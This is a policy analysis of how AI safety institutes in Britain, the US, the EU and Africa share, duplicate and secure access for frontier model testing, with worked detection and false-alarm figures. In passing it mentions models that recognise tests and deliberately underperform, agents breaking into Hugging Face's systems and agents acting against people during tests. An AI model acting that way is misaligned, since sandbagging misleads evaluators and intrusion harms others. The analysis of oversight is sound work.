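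*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025) calls for an African AI safety institute. Only 26.8% of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. The paper argues that tests designed elsewhere miss local dangers. In Kenya's 2022 election, for example, AI-altered audio and social media bots spread false stories that worsened ethnic tensions. It also proposes an annual African Union forum on AI safety and an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages.

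The African plan stated that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute. Adan and colleagues now describe a Kenyan institute with a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, though they found no public record of it having its own dedicated computing power. Adan and Wiaterek worked on both papers, so the two are not independent support for the same argument.

An institute for every African country would be wasteful, since each would need scarce specialists and its own agreements with developers. Countries could share both through a regional institute. It would still need a narrower task than the full range of problems in the African plan, which extends from surveillance to jobs and the climate, because studying them all might leave little time to test models.

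Language testing would be a sensible place to start. The joint exercise showed that automated graders were unreliable in Kiswahili, and some of this work takes little computing power. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, needed only about 20 hours on advanced chips for a study of speech recognition in African languages. But the 12 African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied all relied on temporary resources, such as research grants and free computing credits, and a project that ends with its grant cannot test next year's models.

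The paper recommends that each participant in a joint exercise lead at least one part of it, including the scoring, and get direct access to the models. Participants should also be able to publish separately and keep using the materials they helped make. The Network could offer most of this for open models now, if richer members paid for the computing power. For closed models, Kenya would still need the developer's permission.

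## Duplication and useful repetition

An African institute that tested GLM-5.2 would be at least the third public body to do so, after CAISI and AISI. Another test might be wasteful, but people use the word "duplication" for several kinds of overlap, and some of them are worth funding.

If another institute repeats a hacking test whose result AISI has already published, and nobody learns anything or gains a reason to trust the result, the work is duplication. Replication is a repeat that checks, corrects or extends the first result, such as France's rerun of Singapore's agent test.

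Redundancy means keeping spare capacity in case one body can't do its job. The AI Security Institute needed a back-up in the summer of 2026, when it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 during that pause. NIST includes the model in its list of CAISI's work, so at least one government tester was following it.

Fragmentation occurs when bodies with overlapping authority make demands that a company can't meet at the same time. In September 2026, AISI wanted to test new American models before release, as it usually had. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep the models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. With a launch date close, the companies might have been unable to satisfy both governments.

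### The objection to another body

Adan and colleagues warned in 2024 that it might be wasteful for every country to set up an institute just to join the Network. The general argument against adding another body runs as follows:

1. Few people can do this work.
2. Developers have little time for outside testers before a release.
3. Existing bodies already cover the task.
4. Another body would therefore take away more than it adds.

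Experts are scarce. Brundage and colleagues counted only a few hundred people working full-time on frontier safety testing at the end of 2025. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI's technical staff its most critical asset and want the institute to stick to work where it adds something unique. They give research funding as an example of work to avoid, although AISI already supports a consortium that funds research.

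However, the supply of experts isn't fixed. AISI has brought specialists into government for less than companies would pay them, and an institute in Nairobi or Paris could hire people who would never move to London. Recruiting testers from AISI mostly moves existing experts around, but a new body can also train newcomers. That adds to the supply, though it takes longer than a model release cycle.

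Testing an unreleased model also takes up developers' scarce time, because each outside team needs secure access and engineers to answer its questions. A company may have to provide this support more than once. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, for example, describes partnerships with both the American and the British governments. Testing an open model after release doesn't require this support, so ten institutes could download and test GLM-5.2 without taking up Z.ai's time.

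The claim that existing bodies cover the task is the weakest of the three premises, though it is partly true in the United States. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI has updated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and now has arrangements with at least five major developers. But TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reports that the separate White House review will cover only new closed models. An American company could therefore publish the weights of a powerful model without going through that review.

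The review is also voluntary and focuses on hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The government chooses which models to cover based on their cyber capabilities, so a model with expert knowledge of pathogens but mediocre hacking skills might not qualify, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

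Britain's framework for AI safety also has gaps. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten, including the lack of independent checks on safety claims and of any duty to report incidents. These gaps count against the view that existing bodies are enough, but they are also weak grounds for creating a new one. Most of them concern missing legal powers or rules, and a second institute with no more authority than AISI would leave them open.

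In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, which the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in November 2026, governments accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone. This does not settle how many bodies are needed. Even if experts and time are scarce and another body already does the same work, an additional tester may be worthwhile if it finds enough that the others miss.

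### How much a second tester finds

In a hypothetical example, two bodies test models for a dangerous capability, and each alone detects it 70% of the time when a model has it.

What the second body adds depends on whether the two tend to miss the same things. The correlation between their misses, r, measures this. If r is 0, a miss by one body tells you nothing about whether the other will miss too. If r is 1, they always miss together. The probability that both miss is:

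0.3 × 0.3 + r × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.09 + 0.21r

| Correlation between misses (r) | Both miss | At least one detects | Gain over one body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 91% | 21 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 80.5% | 10.5 percentage points |
| 1 | 30% | 70% | None |

A second body helps to the extent that its methods and blind spots differ from the first body's. If they are identical, a government pays twice for evaluations that miss the same problems.

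The sceptic could fairly ask whether a government should instead spend the second body's budget on improving the first. At r = 0.5, this would be the better choice if it cut the first body's miss rate from 30% to below 19.5%, which more staff or longer tests might achieve. At r = 0, the miss rate would have to fall below 9%, which is much harder.

Real institutes may miss the same things for several reasons. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, so they would share any faults in it. Institutes may also rely on the same public benchmarks or receive the same limited access from a developer. If a model recognises tests and deliberately scores badly, every tester with a similar set-up may underestimate its capabilities.

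The argument for duplication is in tension with the Network's work on common methods. If ten institutes use the same settings, they can compare their scores, but any flaw in those settings affects all ten results. If every member had adopted the token limit that seemed high enough in the Network's 2025 hacking tests, they might all have underestimated later agents in the same way.

Institutes can share what makes results easy to check, such as log formats and methods for reporting uncertainty, while deliberately varying the tasks, prompts and limits. A test in another language or one based on secret information about real attackers is likely to differ more from existing tests than another run of a public benchmark would.

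### The price in false alarms

Having more testers also means more false alarms, where a body reports a dangerous capability the model doesn't have. Undetected cheating by the model is one cause.

Suppose each body in the invented example raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless models, independently of the other. The chance that at least one of them raises a false alarm for a given harmless model is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, almost double the rate for a single body.

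Now suppose they test 100 models, of which ten have the dangerous capability. On average, one body would catch seven of the ten and raise 4.5 false alarms among the other 90. Two fully independent bodies would catch about nine and raise nearly nine false alarms. The second body would therefore add about two detections and roughly four false alarms, and about half of all the alarms would be false.

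This trade-off is worthwhile if the capability could help someone build a weapon and a false alarm causes a week's delay, but not for minor flaws, especially if developers start to dismiss government warnings.

Acting only when both bodies flag a model would cut false alarms to 0.25% of harmless models, but it would catch only 49% of the dangerous ones, fewer than a single tester would. When only one body raises an alarm, it makes more sense to rerun the test and have someone read the transcripts before anybody delays a launch. Rerunning the test takes little effort at this stage because the testers know exactly what to look for.

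### Three tests in 30 days

Whether developers have time for several testers depends partly on how the testers arrange their work. Under the voluntary American review set up by a June 2026 executive order, the government has 30 days to examine a model before the company shares it with other trusted partners. If three public bodies each needed ten days, for example, they would take all 30 days testing one after another, but only ten testing at the same time.

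| | One after another | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| Last result arrives | Day 30 | Day 10 |
| Time left for fixes and retests | None | 20 days |
| If the first test overruns by five days | The last tester gets five days instead of ten | 15 days remain for fixes |
| Demand on the developer | One outside team at a time | Three teams in the same ten days |
| Use of earlier results | Later testers can look elsewhere | None until the tests end |

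When the tests run in sequence, a later tester can skip what an earlier one has covered, and the developer can fix a flaw in time for the next team to check the fix. But every delay affects the last tester, and in this example the developer learns of any flaw that tester finds only on the day the window closes.

Parallel tests work better when the deadline is fixed, provided the developer can support three teams. If all three report the same flaw, some effort is duplicated, but the developer also learns that the flaw is easy to find. The teams could work separately until day 10 so that one team's assumptions don't spread to the others, then compare results and spend the remaining time on their disagreements.

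In the September dispute, AISI apparently lost its chance to influence the release of new models by going second, though it could still test them afterwards. Kelly reports that a senior US official told Politico American agencies had gone first with every new frontier model. Anthropic and OpenAI launched the models in question, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, on 22 September, two days before the news of the White House request.

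According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had withdrawn the request. Testing in parallel is possible again, but although the episode lasted only 17 days, each company made a major release in that time.

### AISI and CAISI

AISI and CAISI overlap most visibly on Chinese open models. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and GLM-5.2 later, and AISI tested both for its study of how far open models trail closed ones.

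CAISI and AISI had partly different reasons for their tests. CAISI's areas of focus include tracking the competition between the United States and China and encouraging other countries to adopt American AI (NIST, 2026). AISI wanted to know how much time defenders have before anyone can download a dangerous model. Where both tested hacking, the overlap is useful replication. A reader who suspects an American centre of scoring Chinese products unfairly can check a British centre's results, and the extra test places no burden on the developer.

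The two institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3 avoided some repeated work. But it produced only one set of results, so it provides less of a check than two separate assessments would. A mistake in a shared set-up would have led both institutes to the same wrong conclusion.

The best remedy is for institutes to share results after each has finished its first round of tests. They could exchange transcripts and failed attempts as well as scores, and repeat only the tests that gave surprising or conflicting results. Similarly, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) provides for the two countries to share information on frontier risks and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

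Dividing the subjects between AISI and CAISI would save more money, but would leave each country dependent on the other. That looks unwise after a year in which AISI had to pause its riskiest tests and briefly lost its early access to American models. The two problems overlapped for about a week in late September.

### CAISI and the security agencies

Specialisation suits the American agencies better because they all answer to the same government. NIST gives CAISI the lead on unclassified evaluations and tells it to coordinate with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. The NSA leads the secret benchmark. CAISI can therefore concentrate on methods and tests it can discuss with companies and scientists, while the NSA uses knowledge of attackers that it can't publish.

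The division is less clear in practice. The Congressional Research Service found that the executive order didn't specify which organisations should do technical work such as developing the benchmark, or what resources they would have. The order relies on existing budgets. In October, the president announced another body, a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that the force's members include the vice-president and the treasury secretary.

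A written division of work would help reduce duplication by naming an agency for each danger and setting a rule for models that fall between two agencies. It would also reduce security risks. The Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers, and each additional agency that stores them gives attackers another target.

In the invented example, specialisation lowers detection. If only the NSA tests hacking and only CAISI tests biology, each subject has one tester again, and detection falls back to 70%. For the most severe dangers, the agencies should keep a small team that occasionally checks the specialist's work. Merging CAISI into the NSA would make that harder, and would probably end much of the public reporting that other countries can use.

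### Europe's two levels

The EU and France are separate members of the Network, although the AI Office's rules apply in France. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) treats the Office's safety unit as similar to a national institute. If a developer has to take much the same test in Brussels and in Paris, one of the tests is probably duplication.

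Mutual recognition would solve this. Each body would accept the other's result as if it had run the test itself, so the developer would need to take it only once. This works best for routine tests with a clear method. Before accepting a French result, the AI Office would need to know which model version France had tested, how it had set up and scored the test, and where to find the logs. The Network's members have made a start by agreeing on principles of reproducibility and transparency, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026).

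Recognition would be much harder to extend to the United States. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House planned to reveal its framework for vetting models only to participating companies. A European official can't tell whether an American test is equivalent to a European one if the American method is secret.

Bodies within the EU could also merge, and the workshop behind Ziosi and colleagues' memo discussed regional institutes. Small member states with no testers of their own would gain most from a shared institute. France has more to lose, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and French security services may not want to share their knowledge of threats with Brussels. If member states instead recognised each other's routine tests, French staff would have more time for sensitive security work and for tests in French.

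### The two scientific panels

The case for a merger is strongest for the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel, at least for part of their work. Both draw on the same literature and have Yoshua Bengio as a chair, so they are likely to have many of the same blind spots. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of experts involved.

Some of the American companies and academics who contribute to the Safety Report might leave if it were fully merged into the UN panel and their government opposed that body. If the panel were merged into the report instead, it would lose the General Assembly's backing.

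The two could share the groundwork and still write separate reports. One team would collect the studies, check their methods and record corrections, and each group of experts would draw its own conclusions from the shared collection. A mistake in the collection would affect both reports, but a mistake in a widely cited study can already do that. The experts would have more time for questions where their remits differ, such as the effects of AI on countries without an institute.

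## Access to models and legal authority

Institutes need access to a model before they can evaluate it. AISI could measure how well GLM-5.2 hacks because Z.ai had published the weights. The developer of a closed model decides what outsiders see, which limits what they can conclude.

### What each kind of access reveals

The most basic access is the public interface, where a tester sends questions and reads answers like any customer. This is enough to show that customers can do something dangerous with the product. But the results come too late to affect the launch, and the tester learns little from a refusal about what the model could do if it complied.

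A tester who gets the model before release can report flaws while the developer still has time to fix them. But the developer may keep adjusting the model until launch, so the tester also needs to know what changed after the test.

Testers need access to a model both with and without its safeguards to tell whether it is weak or well guarded. The version without safeguards shows what the model itself can do. Suppose a model could complete a dangerous task in half of its attempts, but its safeguards block nine attempts out of ten. A tester using only the ordinary version will see a success rate of about 5% (0.5 × 0.1) and may conclude that the model is not very capable. If a criminal then finds a jailbreak that gets past the safeguards half the time, the success rate rises to 25% (0.5 × 0.5).

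Internal documents help testers check what a company has told the public. METR could judge what Anthropic had cut from its published safety document only because it had read the original. Internal documents can also show which tests the developer ran and whether anyone objected to a model's launch.

A tester who has a model's weights can run a private copy, train it further to see whether dangerous abilities emerge, and study its internal workings. Developers have good reason to refuse to share the weights, because anyone who stole them from an institute would have the whole model.

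| Access | What a tester can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether customers can misuse the released product in a particular way | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Unreleased model | Which flaws the developer could still fix | Whether the launched version behaves the same way |
| Version without safeguards | What the model itself can do | How well the public version is protected |
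| Internal documents | Whether the company's tests and decisions match its public claims | Dangers that the company never looked for |
| Weights | What the model can do after further training, and something of how it works | What the company knew and how it decided to launch |

These kinds of access cannot be ranked simply by how much they reveal. If a company is careless, an auditor who has only its documents may learn more about it than an engineer who has only the model's weights. Time also matters, since a tester with full access for two days may find less than one with ordinary access for a month.

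### Seeing a model and stopping one

The power to obtain a model for testing is separate from the power to restrict its release. A government that can test a model but cannot restrict its release may find a danger and be unable to do anything about it. If it can restrict release but cannot obtain the model for testing, it may block the model on poor evidence.

Britain's AISI has neither power. In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit a release if AISI found that a model posed a serious risk of helping people develop weapons of mass destruction. Narayan replied that the government wanted to regulate AI at the point of use, and referred to laws covering particular sectors. This approach works reasonably well for a medical chatbot, because a health regulator can act against the company that sells it. It works much less well for a general-purpose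 model that gives a terrorist useful advice, because the harmful use is already a crime and no regulator will see it in advance.

A government can restrict a model without giving its testing body the power to do so. CAISI cannot restrict models, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the US administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

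| Body or process | Can it require access? | Can it restrict a release? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | No | No |
| CAISI | No | No |
| US review under Executive Order 14409 | No, developers volunteer | No, the order creates no licence |
| EU AI Office, for the European Commission | Yes | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| Auditors under the Illinois law | The developer must have an audit | The law's main tool is the audit, not a licence |

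### What developers have agreed to

At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, developers agreed to submit new models to Britain's AISI. Wired-Gov reported that by May 2024 a House of Commons committee wanted the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models. Naming developers would have put pressure on them without a new law. AISI now evaluates models both before and after release, which Narayan described in October 2025 as voluntary collaboration.

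The American agreements work similarly. NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release. According to the Congressional Research Service, these agreements did not require public transparency about the tests and did not cover every frontier company.

Voluntary access helps evaluators because a cooperative developer can switch off safeguards, as OpenAI did for the Zero Energy test, explain an odd result and lend engineers. A reluctant company would do none of this well. But the developer also chooses which models to submit, and when. According to Westminster Brief, a minister praised AISI in May 2026 as one of the few labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before deployment, including on Anthropic's Mythos model. Four months later, Anthropic released a new Mythos model without AISI's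 involvement.

### Executive Order 14409

The voluntary American review rests on an order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Its text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a process with four parts:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold. The director of the NSA, which itself hacks foreign targets, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials.
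2. A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies.
3. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are a maximum, and the order sets no minimum. The period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch. For example, a company that gives the government a model on 1 March and shares it with selected banks on 31 March has provided the full 30 days, even if the public doesn't get the model until May. Another company could allow only three days and still comply with the order.

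The order requires agencies to protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property and to guard against misuse by insiders. The Congressional Research Service notes that participants may still face probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of the company's own attempts to break it. Their answers would give the government something closer to internal documents than ordinary test results.

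NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only consults on the design of the process. This makes sense for a benchmark based on secret knowledge of attackers.

The order also rules out using its review as the basis for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer can therefore decline the review without breaking the order. This limit applies to the section on frontier models and leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, so the government may still have other ways to act against the model. A company that has already had to suspend a model may also hesitate to refuse a voluntary request.

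Congress could replace this arrangement with a legal duty. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a House bill, would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a discussion draft, includes security testing of frontier models.

Officials completed the framework in August, but the administration had not published it by early September. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes growing concern about the administration's refusal to publish it. The benchmark probably has to stay secret because its questions could help attackers, but keeping the procedure secret is harder to justify. If a model launches without a government review, outsiders can't tell whether it fell below the threshold or its developer declined to take part.

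### The dispute of autumn 2026

Early in September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The model was Anthropic's most capable in cybersecurity and biology, two of AISI's main subjects. Oral (2026) reports in *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı* that only selected US organisations could use the model at first.

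Anthropic's decision made people in Britain fear that only the US government would review frontier models in future. News of the White House's request to OpenAI and Anthropic came about two weeks later.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | News outlets report that Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI | Press reports |
| 22 September | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5; OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Public launches |
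| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them | Two unnamed sources, one of them a senior US official |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the administration has reversed the request | Newspaper report |
| 12 October | Britain's AI minister says that AISI will keep its access to models before release | On the record |

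Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) identifies Politico's sources as the official and a person familiar with the matter. The White House and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. Kelly, also citing unnamed sources, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The account is credible, particularly since a minister later spoke publicly about AISI's access, but the exact wording of the request is unknown.

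The unnamed official justified the request by saying that "they're American companies" and that the United States had followed this policy with every new frontier model. Politico also reported that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

The security reason is the stronger of the two. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, each additional organisation with access adds another place where the model or its findings could leak. It makes sense to let American agencies patch their systems first. But AISI is part of an allied government and had tested frontier models for years, so the added risk was probably small. British hospitals and banks use much of the same software and would also benefit from an early warning.

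The companies' nationality is a much weaker reason, because it would apply equally to a model that posed no unusual danger and could justify testing in Washington first even when the delay made Britain less safe.

If the policy already applied in early September, it may also explain why Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1. Anthropic released the model first to selected American organisations, which resembles the order's system of trusted partners. This explanation is a guess, because a company may leave out a tester for other reasons, such as a tight schedule or a dispute over terms.

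The Telegraph reported the reversal 17 days after Politico reported the request. The White House may have made the request earlier, so the restriction could have lasted longer. The Straits Times described the reversal as a softer stance on international safety work. Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

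The firmest evidence that access resumed is the minister's statement, which Stan (2026) reported on 12 October in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. Resuming access restored the previous arrangement without making it more secure. The White House could make the same request again at any time, and a developer could exclude AISI for its own reasons. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted.

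### The European Union's powers

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a company that provides a general-purpose model in the EU to hand over documents and other information. The AI Office does this work on the Commission's behalf. A company that supplies incorrect or misleading information risks a fine.

Under Article 92 of the Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the information is not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or to investigate a "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Office to such a risk. The Office can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing. Article 92 covers most of the kinds of access in the first table, but using it requires people who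 know what to ask for.

The Commission can also act on its findings by asking a company to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access for an evaluation. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million, which is a credible threat even to a large developer.

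The Commission's power to fine these companies took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the obligations did. Four months later, the power had still been little tested. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, which further limits what can be learned from the first months.

The Act does not require approval before a launch, so the Commission may well test a model after its release. It can learn about a powerful model earlier, because a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the conditions for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets them if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The notice gives the AI Office time to ask questions, but not the right to delay the launch until they are answered.

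Even these powers might not have secured access to Mythos 5.1. The EU's rules mainly concern models on its own market, and Anthropic at first offered it only to selected American organisations. A model that a company uses only in its own California offices would be even harder for the EU to access.

### Illinois and compulsory audits

Illinois chose to require audits instead of giving a public laboratory the right to test models. The state's SB 315 was signed in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

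The law addresses a gap left by AISI and CAISI, since an auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety rules. A developer also can't avoid the audit by withholding a model from a particular tester.

A yearly audit is too slow to replace testing before release. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 within about three weeks of each other, so several models could launch before an annual audit covered them. Auditors can still find bad practices before the next launch, but how much they find will depend on who they are, and qualified auditors are scarce.

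### The case for giving AISI legal powers

The British government has come close to legislating before. In September 2024, it was reportedly planning a bill to make developers' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. In January 2025, it agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised a consultation on binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

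By July 2025, the emphasis had changed. Asked whether AISI would receive statutory powers, Clark (2025) said in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems at the point of use. In April 2026, Narayan described AISI's job as building an evidence base on the risks to inform government decisions.

Pressure for a law grew during 2026. In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when it found harm. The group praised AISI's technical ability but said the institute was disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

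In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she also asked what incident reporting the government required. Ten days later, Parliament's human rights committee called for a new oversight body "with teeth" (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026).

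*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, made the most detailed case. The committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, argues that a voluntary system cannot ensure that testers see new models before launch, that companies disclose incidents, or that anyone acts when a public body and a developer assess a model differently. The September dispute had just illustrated the problem with access. The lack of guaranteed action is arguably more serious, because a developer could give AISI perfect access, receive an alarming result and launch the model anyway.

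Several of the ten gaps the committee identifies concern access or control. Britain has no legal power to obtain models or to restrict or halt their deployment, and it has insufficient safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights. The committee also wants stronger controls on training and on how companies use models internally before release. Other gaps concern who decides what risk is acceptable, who pays for harm, and how the law protects whistleblowers.

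The committee suggests combining targeted laws, a duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention, because it does not think one new power would be enough. It thinks a government accountable to Parliament should decide what level of risk is acceptable. Under that principle, AISI could supply evidence for a ban, but ministers or a regulator would have to decide whether to impose it.

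### The government's first answer

Twelve days after the report, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told senior MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". He called for international agreement on four guardrails, including that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks (Self, 2026, *Burnham*).

According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. His announcement did not give AISI a legal right to obtain models. The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

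The speech accepted the committee's view that developers' safety claims need independent checks. But Burnham described something experts "can" do without explaining what happens if a company refuses, which is the committee's main complaint about the present system. The speech was not the formal reply that governments normally give a committee within two months.

### Why a testing body might not want the power

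The best-developed argument against making AISI a regulator is in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with contributors from industry, academia and civil society. The paper proposed putting AISI on a statutory footing as an independent technical body without regulatory powers. It compared this body to NIST in the United States and the National Physical Laboratory in Britain, which people respect for their measurements.

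The paper's main reason is that AISI needs a good working relationship with industry, and that becoming a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted and independent technical body. Developers might share less with a regulator that could fine them than with a technical partner.

This argument has some force, and invented figures can show when it matters. Suppose a tester finds a dangerous capability 70% of the time when the developer cooperates, but 40% of the time when the developer provides only the legal minimum. A voluntary system with cooperative developers would then find more dangers than a law under which every company provided only the minimum, as long as developers submitted more than 57% of the dangerous models (0.4 ÷ 0.7). If they submitted 90%, the voluntary system would find 63% of the dangers, compared with 40% under the law.

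The calculation changes if companies keep cooperating under the law, since testers could then find up to 70%. It also changes if developers withhold the models that most need testing. Anthropic, normally one of the more cooperative developers, left AISI out of the release of its most capable model in cybersecurity and biology. One case does not establish a pattern, but it shows that the share of models submitted is a poor guide to how much of the danger is tested.

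A law would probably matter more for developers that have used outside testers less consistently, such as Meta, Mistral and xAI. These developers have no close working relationship with testers that a legal minimum could damage.

Part of the paper's case is also out of date. In 2024, its contributors judged that frontier models posed limited cyber and biological risks, so restrictive rules were not yet justified. But they supported making some voluntary commitments binding and accepted that Britain might eventually need a new regulator. Since then, models have learned to break into simulated company networks, and agents have acted against real people during a test. These events weaken the case for delaying restrictive rules, though they do not show that the body that tests models should also regulate them.

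### Dividing the powers

A government can keep testing separate from enforcement and still make access compulsory. The Tony Blair Institute uses the National Data Guardian as its example. The Guardian has statutory independence and issues guidance on health data, while the Information Commissioner's Office holds the regulatory powers. For AI, a regulator could demand access to a model, AISI could test it, and the regulator could decide what to do with the results.

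| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AISI relies on voluntary access | Companies may share more than a law would require | They can also refuse |
| AISI can demand models but not restrict them | Testers can examine models that companies would rather withhold | A company can ignore the results |
| A regulator demands models and AISI tests them | AISI does not have to punish the companies it works with | The regulator needs enough expertise to understand AISI's findings |
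| AISI tests models and regulates releases | The people who find a danger can act quickly | Companies may become guarded, and nobody separate checks AISI's judgement |

The Tony Blair Institute also wants AISI to share relevant information with regulators, so separating the two protects developers' trust less than it first appears to. A developer's lawyers will know that anything the company shows AISI could reach a regulator within days. Clear rules would help, such as requiring AISI to report severe dangers while keeping a company's routine technical discussions confidential.

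Even so, the split seems better than making AISI the regulator. AISI could report an uncertain result without immediately having to decide whether to stop a launch worth billions. The regulator could weigh that result against the company's evidence and the drawbacks of delay, and a court could review the decision. This process would take longer, so the regulator would need a temporary power to pause a release in an emergency.

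The government could also give companies a commercial reason to cooperate by buying only models that a qualified tester had examined. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for evaluating AI in critical infrastructure, and that Britain's national accreditation service certify the firms that meet them. This purchasing rule would not require a new regulator, but it would have little influence over a developer that did not want government contracts.

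### What British law could reach

The committee acknowledges that most leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Britain could still attach conditions to selling a model in the country. Some companies might comply because the market is valuable, while others might launch in Britain later or not at all.

Such a law might not have resolved the September dispute. If British law had required OpenAI to submit a model and the White House had asked it not to, the company would probably have sided with its own government. In July, the Commons science committee had warned that recent American restrictions on advanced models showed that even allies could cut Britain off from critical technologies, according to MLex. An agreement between Britain and the United States on simultaneous testing would address this problem more directly than a British statute. The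 statute would be more useful when a company was reluctant but its government did not object.

Neither would help much if the danger arose before a company planned any release. In a letter to Burnham published on 30 November, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They added that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way", as Self reports. A right to test models shortly before launch would miss such an acceleration, because the company might not have offered the important model to anyone. To detect it, AISI or a regulator would need access during development, including to internal records of how much work the models were doing.

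## Independence from developers and governments

An evaluator that needs a company's internal records depends on the company to provide them or on a government to compel it to. That dependence may affect what the evaluator asks or reports. An evaluator is independent only to the extent that it can choose its questions, obtain evidence and report its findings without the consent of those affected.

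Hardly any body is independent of everyone. A public agency may take no money from developers and still have to do what ministers want. It is therefore more useful to check six kinds of control separately:

1. Who pays for the work?
2. Who grants access to the models?
3. Who appoints the head, and who can dismiss them?
4. Who picks the questions?
5. Who can edit or block a report?
6. Where do staff come from, and where do they go next?

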